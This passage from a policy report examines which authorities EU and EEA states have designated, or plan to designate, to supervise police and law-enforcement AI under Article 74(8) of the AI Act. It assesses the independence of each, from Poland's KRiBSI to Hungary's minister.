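Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had asked for a role. In March 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, told parliament and the government that the Garante had the necessary expertise and independence. In its opinion on the government's bill that August, the Garante asked for responsibility for the systems covered by Article 74(8).

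The European Commission raised the same issue in its November 2024 opinion on the bill, reminding Italy that the supervisors of these systems must have the independence the directive requires. The opinion came before the final vote and did not establish a breach, but it makes it hard for Italy to claim it was unaware of the problem.

The Italian government kept both agencies. The final law leaves the Garante's existing powers intact, but this does not resolve the objection, because ACN still enforces the AI Act.

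The law also gave the government a year to adopt decrees adapting Italian law to the AI Act, including rules on police use of AI. Those decrees could have transferred supervision of Article 74(8) systems to the Garante. The initial period ended in October 2026, and no decree making that transfer is confirmed. Unless one has been adopted, the Italian law in force names a supervisor for police AI but probably does not make it independent enough.

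### Poland

Poland's law creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in its Polish initials). The Sejm, the lower house, passed the act on 11 June 2026, the same day as the German vote. The upper house proposed amendments on 25 June (Senat RP, *Uchwała Senatu Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w sprawie ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, 2026), and a Sejm committee considered them on 2 July (Sejm, *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii*, 2026). The final act is dated 3 July and appeared in the official journal on 27 July. Polish acts normally take effect 14 days after publication but can set different dates.

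*Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026) makes KRiBSI the market surveillance authority for AI systems and the single point of contact. Its general remit includes AI used by the ordinary police. The act requires KRiBSI to cooperate with the prosecutor general on AI used to prosecute offenders, but does not make the prosecutor general a supervisor.

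The security and intelligence services are an exception. The Polish act excludes national security matters and makes the prime minister, or a minister who coordinates the services, responsible for checking how they use AI. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for national security. But Poland's Internal Security Agency also investigates crimes. If it used the same face-matching system for counter-intelligence and an ordinary criminal case, the AI Act could apply to the system's use in the criminal case, and a prime minister could not be the independent supervisor that Article 74(8) requires.

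#### Who sits on the commission

KRiBSI has seven members: a chair, two deputies and four people chosen by other regulators. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody can serve more than two terms. The chair must have a strong record in AI and at least three years' management experience in information technology. Parliament can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest or a long illness. These rules fit the directive well, except that they don't require data protection experience.

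The chair appoints the deputies for five years after an open competition. The data protection office nominates one of the selection panel's five members, but the chair makes the final choice. It is debatable whether the chair counts as an independent appointing body under Article 43.

The other four members come from the competition and consumer authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. Together they hold four of the seven votes, a majority. The act declares them independent in their work for KRiBSI, but its rules on membership give them no fixed term and no protection against removal, so a regulator could perhaps replace its representative after an unwelcome vote. They are also unpaid, which suggests that KRiBSI will be a part-time duty for most of its members.

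KRiBSI depends heavily on the digital ministry as well. The ministry provides KRiBSI's office and administrative support. KRiBSI can authorise ministry employees to carry out inspections and other tasks, but it must take the final decisions itself. Those employees are independent when they act on its behalf, but they remain on the ministry's staff. The act ties KRiBSI's finances to the digital affairs part of the state budget. If the chair's post becomes vacant, the digital minister chooses which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

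This dependence is the clearest conflict with Article 42. Because parliament appoints the chair, the chair is more independent than the head of Spain's AESIA, which also sits within a ministry. But if police software needs testing, the chair will have to rely on people whose careers depend on the government.

#### The data protection office

Poland's data protection office, UODO, headed by Mirosław Wróblewski since January 2024, had wanted to supervise these systems itself. The act instead requires KRiBSI to cooperate with UODO on regulatory sandboxes that involve personal data. Fundamental rights authorities can attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote, and KRiBSI's chair decides which bodies are on the list of these authorities. UODO has no vote on AI Act decisions, although four other regulators do.

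That balance is strange for police AI, because the broadcasting council's representative will vote on a face-matching system used by detectives, while the office that already supervises police data will not. The composition makes more sense for KRiBSI's wider work on consumer products, finance and media, but lawmakers could have created a separate panel for Article 74(8) systems, as Germany did.

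#### When KRiBSI does not answer

The shortage of independent staff could also affect which systems KRiBSI examines. A company can ask for a binding opinion on how the AI Act applies to its product for 150 złoty (about €35). KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in particularly complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation counts as KRiBSI's opinion.

A developer might ask KRiBSI to confirm that its tool for ranking suspects is not high-risk. If KRiBSI did not answer in time, it would be bound by the developer's view in that case. It could later withdraw an incorrect opinion, but the developer would face no negative consequences for having relied on it in the meantime. The Dutch draft creates a similar risk by treating some unanswered requests for real-world tests as approved. The Polish rule could go further by keeping a system outside the high-risk requirements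 until KRiBSI noticed the mistake.

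## The Nordic and Baltic states, Belgium, Austria, and southern and central Europe

None of these twenty states has a confirmed supervisor for police AI. Fourteen had not named one at the latest confirmed date, which for most is 17 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute last updated its survey. The other six have designated authorities under the AI Act, but none of those authorities is confirmed as responsible for Article 74(8) systems.

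| State | Body for Article 74(8) systems | Legal instrument | Status | Date of status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Not named | Law 467 of 2025 (bans only); replacement bill | Law in force; bill lapsed | 6 August 2026 |
| Finland | Unconfirmed | Law 1377/2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Sweden | Not named | Government proposal | Proposal | 17 June 2026 |
| Norway | Not named | Planned national law | AI Act not yet part of the EEA Agreement | 17 June 2026 |
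| Belgium | Not named | None | Gap; coalition agreement only | 17 June 2026 |
| Austria | Not named | None | Gap | 17 June 2026 |
| Malta | Unconfirmed | National designation | Authorities designated | 17 June 2026 |
| Slovakia | Not named | Draft law | Draft | 17 June 2026 |
| Hungary | Unconfirmed | Government Decree 344/2025 | Minister designated | 17 June 2026 |
| Cyprus | Unconfirmed | National designation | Authority designated | 17 June 2026 |
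| Lithuania | Unconfirmed | National law | Authority designated | 17 June 2026 |
| Slovenia | Unconfirmed | National law | In force since November 2025 | 17 June 2026 |
| Latvia | Not named | Ministry report | Recommendation | 17 June 2026 |
| Estonia | Not named | None | Gap | 17 June 2026 |
| Czechia | Not named | Bill | Proposal | 17 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Not named | None | Gap | 17 June 2026 |
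| Romania | Not named | Government memorandum of March 2026 | Proposal | 17 June 2026 |
| Bulgaria | Not named | None | Gap | 17 June 2026 |
| Greece | Not named | None | Gap; draft law expected | 17 June 2026 |
| Portugal | Not named | None | Announcement of September 2025 | 17 June 2026 |

### Denmark

Denmark was one of the first states to designate authorities in law, but Law 467, in force since 2 August 2025, covers only the practices that the AI Act bans. It names no supervisor for high-risk systems or for the transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes. Those transparency rules had just begun to apply when B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on them on 6 August and carried a statement from the digital ministry that it was still choosing authorities.

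Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the text of Law 467, divides supervision of the bans among three authorities. The Agency for Digital Government supervises five of them, including those on manipulation and social scoring. The data protection authority, Datatilsynet, supervises the two bans closest to police work, which cover predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime and using biometrics to infer traits such as race or religion. The Court Administration supervises the courts' use of banned systems outside their judicial work. When a court acts judicially, it decides for itself whether its use of AI is lawful, subject to appeal within four weeks. The Dutch draft would give that decision to someone other than the judges using the system.

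Denmark's Law 467 omits the ban on live face recognition by police in public places, probably because the AI Act's recitals exempt Denmark from that ban under its opt-out from EU justice and home affairs. Denmark still needs an Article 74(8) supervisor because the general high-risk rules rest on the EU's internal market powers. The Danish government has accepted that Article 74(8) applies.

The law also lists the bans by letter, so it quickly became outdated. The 2026 Omnibus added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS. Unless parliament has amended Law 467, it doesn't assign either ban to an authority.

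The law gives supervisors strong powers to enforce the bans it does cover. They can enter business premises without a court order, test a system on the spot, order compliance and temporarily stop the supply of a system that may pose a risk. The digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, had completed its first inspections by September 2026, according to its notice *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

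#### The argument over Datatilsynet

Marie Bjerre, then Denmark's digital minister, made the country's digital agency the national coordinator. In May 2024 Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, a member of parliament for the Socialist People's Party, asked how a government agency could supervise AI independently. Bjerre (2024), in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 23. maj 2024*, replied that only a few provisions of the AI Act, including Article 74(8), require the same independence as the GDPR. She interpreted the Act's general independence requirement in the same way as the one in product-safety law.

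Bech-Nielsen then asked what Datatilsynet would do. In a second answer, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 31. maj 2024* (2024), Bjerre denied a press report that Datatilsynet would supervise all high-risk systems. She said the government had not yet decided what tasks Datatilsynet would have under Article 74(8).

Bjerre's distinction is sound, but it rules out an ordinary government agency as the supervisor of police AI.

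The government put off that choice. In February 2025 Bjerre's successor, Caroline Stage Olsen, introduced the bill that became Law 467. Her *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2025) described its purpose as supervision of the bans. In September the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, opened a consultation on a replacement law that would also cover high-risk systems and transparency. Its *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the intended start date.

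The replacement would divide supervision by sector. The digital agency would remain the coordinator and the Court Administration would remain responsible for supervising the courts, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. Datatilsynet's role in supervising police and migration AI under the bill is unconfirmed. The Court Administration is an awkward choice of supervisor because it also administers the courts and might have to inspect software it bought itself.

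KL, the municipalities' association, asked for a clear, unified supervisory structure in its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) and warned that having several market surveillance authorities could cause confusion. This objection is fair for a municipality's everyday software but weaker for police AI, where Article 74(8) itself may require a different supervisor.

Parliament was due to take up the bill on 17 March 2026, but a general election intervened and the bill lapsed. In August the ministry expected to reintroduce it as soon as possible in the parliamentary year starting that autumn. Its reintroduction is unconfirmed.

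Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the news agency Ritzau that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the industry association Dansk Industri said that companies can't postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year. The delay does less immediate harm in policing, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. But the supervisor will need staff who can test police software by then, and Denmark has not yet decided which authority will take on that role.

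### Finland, Sweden and Norway

Finland has gone further with Eduskunta's *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta* (2025), Law 1377/2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026, three days after its publication. The law divides supervision among existing authorities, including the energy and medicines regulators, and makes the transport and communications agency, Traficom, the single point of contact.

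Section 4 of the text that Finland's parliament adopted, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 162/2025 vp* (2025), makes the data protection ombudsman the supervisor of the AI Act's bans. Because the section refers to Article 5 as a whole, the ombudsman's remit includes the ban on live face recognition by police, which Danish law leaves out, and should extend to the two bans added by the Omnibus.

Those powers leave open who supervises high-risk police systems. If Finnish detectives matched a CCTV still of a burglary suspect against a database, the ombudsman's power over banned practices would not by itself allow an inspection of the software's accuracy, because the AI Act permits such searches under conditions. The ombudsman is still the most likely supervisor because it already has the necessary independence, and Pinto's 2025 survey listed Finland among the states planning to give their data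 protection authorities a market surveillance role. It is unconfirmed whether the enacted law makes the ombudsman responsible for Article 74(8) systems.

The Finnish government has since drafted a permit procedure for identifying people in recorded footage, in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026). The police would need a permit to run a particular search. A market surveillance authority would still have to check whether the product works as its maker promises, so one body could issue permits and another check products. It is unconfirmed whether the draft has been adopted.

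Sweden's government has proposed the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) as coordinator and single point of contact, with other agencies supervising their own sectors. The data protection authority, IMY, would be the simplest choice for police AI, but a formal role for it is unconfirmed. Sweden's constitution bars ministers from deciding how an agency handles an individual case, which would give PTS an advantage over many regulators elsewhere. This rule partly meets Article 42 of the Law Enforcement Directive, but it doesn't cover the directive's guarantees on dismissal and terms of office, which Swedish legislators would have to check separately.

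Norway is outside the EU, so the AI Act will bind it only after the Act is incorporated into the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, which extends much EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In June 2026, the three states were still examining the Act with the EU and were observers at meetings of the AI Board, where member states coordinate.

Norway has chosen its communications authority, Nkom, as national coordinator and single point of contact. The government expected a national law to take effect in the summer of 2026, but it is not confirmed that the law has taken effect or that the Act has been incorporated into the EEA Agreement. Nkom's coordinating role doesn't make it the supervisor of police AI. Norway could give that task to its data protection authority without creating a new independent body, because it already applies the Law Enforcement Directive through its association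 with the Schengen area.

### Belgium and Austria

Belgium's federal coalition agreement for 2025–2029 points to the telecoms regulator, BIPT, as the main market surveillance authority. Austria's 2023 package of AI measures indicated that an AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, would eventually take the role. Neither government had appointed a market surveillance or notifying authority by 17 June 2026.

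Other surveys present arrangements in both countries as more settled. Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (April 2026) includes Belgium among states that have tasked telecoms regulators with enforcement. Cabas Arráiz's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (1 September 2026) places both countries among those with one central authority. These descriptions fit the expected models, but neither a coalition agreement nor an advice desk gives any authority the power to inspect a police system. No formal designation after June has been confirmed in either country.

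Telecoms regulators are a better fit for Article 74(8) than ministries. The EU's telecoms code already requires them to act independently, refuse outside instructions in their regulatory work and have separate annual budgets. It also limits the grounds for dismissing their heads. But the minimum term it sets for those heads is three years, one year less than under the Law Enforcement Directive, and it does not require experience in data protection. Its guarantees also might not cover a new task such as supervising police AI. Belgium could fill these gaps in its implementing law. Austria would also have to address RTR's status as a state-owned company.

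Belgium could assign police AI to its Supervisory Body for Police Information, an option overlooked in the talk of BIPT. This body already oversees how the police handle personal data, while the general data protection authority covers most other sectors. Article 74(8) would allow the choice because it accepts authorities competent under either the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. Belgium would still need a supervisor for AI used in migration, courts and elections.

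Austria's old data protection commission failed the EU's independence test in a 2012 ruling, and Austria then set up a new authority. Choosing that authority to supervise police AI would avoid another argument over a regulator with links to government.

The EDPB has asked in general terms for data protection authorities to be given the role, but the two authorities' positions on their own country's choice are unconfirmed. Both countries held elections in 2024 and got new governments only in early 2025. The long coalition negotiations probably contributed to the delays, but they don't explain why neither country had designated anyone more than a year after its new government took office.

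### Malta, Slovakia and Hungary

Malta has made its Information and Data Protection Commissioner a market surveillance authority alongside the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which is the lead authority and single point of contact. The commissioner could supervise police AI without any new guarantees of independence, but the division of work between the two authorities is unconfirmed. If the digital authority is responsible for any Article 74(8) systems, it would have to pass the same test as Germany's chamber.

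Slovakia's draft law would make the Office for Digital Integrity the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority, with sectoral roles for the Office for Personal Data Protection and the Ministry of Justice. The data protection office could be well suited to supervising police AI. The ministry's role is more troubling if it includes software that judges use to research the law or apply it to a case. A ministry takes political direction, so it couldn't meet Article 42, and inspecting judges' tools would bring the government close to their work. The draft would be easier to defend if the ministry supervised only systems outside Article 74(8), such as ordinary office software in courts.

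In Hungary, Government Decree 344/2025 makes the Minister for Enterprise Development the single point of contact and the market surveillance authority, so the minister holds the enforcement role directly. Ireland's contact point is also a minister, but Ireland spreads enforcement across many bodies.

A serving minister can't meet the conditions for Article 74(8) systems. A minister belongs to the government that runs the police and shares responsibility for its policies, which is incompatible with Article 42. The minister must also help businesses grow, and those businesses could include the company selling the software.

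Tenure is a second obstacle, because a minister has no guaranteed term and a prime minister can have a minister replaced for political reasons. A promise not to interfere in AI cases would not remove either obstacle.

Hungary could comply through a separate rule that assigns supervision of police AI to its National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, or to an independent unit protected from the minister's influence. Whether such a rule exists is unconfirmed. If it doesn't, and the decree covers these systems, Hungary has designated a supervisor for police AI that Article 74(8) doesn't allow.

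The Omnibus would make that arrangement worse. The data protection authority is the only Hungarian body on the Commission's list of fundamental rights authorities. If it investigated a wrongful face match, it would have to ask the minister for the AI Act documents and any further technical tests, though it could still question the police directly under data protection law.

### The Baltic states, Cyprus and Slovenia

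Lithuania has named its Communications Regulatory Authority as market surveillance authority and single point of contact. According to Pinto's survey, Lithuania's plan left out the data protection authority. If the communications regulator's remit includes police AI, Lithuania must show that the regulator's terms of office and protection from dismissal match those in the Law Enforcement Directive. It is not confirmed that the remit includes police AI or that the regulator has these guarantees.

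Latvia was less advanced than the European Commission's list of contact points suggests. The list names the Consumer Rights Protection Centre without marking the decision as pending, but in June the centre's role was still a recommendation in a ministry report, which proposed 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities. Pinto counted the data protection authority among those planned, but the plan doesn't show which authority would inspect police software.

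The Commission's list marks Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, as awaiting final adoption, although the country's law entered into force in November 2025. AKOS is one of several market surveillance authorities under that law. Pinto had found that the plans included a role for the data protection authority, so Slovenia may well have a suitable supervisor, but the final allocation of Article 74(8) systems is unconfirmed.

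In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications is the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The plan that Pinto recorded in July 2025 also included the data protection authority. The government may have dropped that part or kept a smaller role for the authority. If the communications commissioner now supervises everything, the office needs to be independent enough to supervise police AI, even though most of its AI work will concern ordinary products. Luxembourg's bill would also concentrate work in one body, but that body is the data protection authority.

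Estonia had not appointed any authority by June, though Cabas Arráiz places it among the centralised states. A ministry handled the policy in September 2024, when it represented Estonia at the AI Board, but it may not be the body that will inspect systems.

### Czechia, Romania, Portugal and the states without a plan

Three more governments favour telecoms regulators. The Czech bill would make the Czech Telecommunication Office the main market surveillance authority, and Pinto found no such role for the data protection authority in the Czech plans. Romania's government adopted a memorandum in March 2026 proposing its communications regulator, ANCOM. Portugal's Secretary of State for Digitalisation announced in September 2025 that the communications authority, ANACOM, would take the role, but the government had not identified a notifying authority by June 2026.

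The Czech bill has a practical advantage over the Romanian and Portuguese plans because legislators can still amend it to protect the regulator's independence or assign police AI to another authority. Romania and Portugal must first turn their choices into law.

Bulgaria, Croatia and Greece had neither designated authorities nor published a government plan for Article 74(8) systems by 17 June. Bulgaria's Ministry of Electronic Governance was coordinating the work. Greece expected draft legislation that month, but its publication is unconfirmed.
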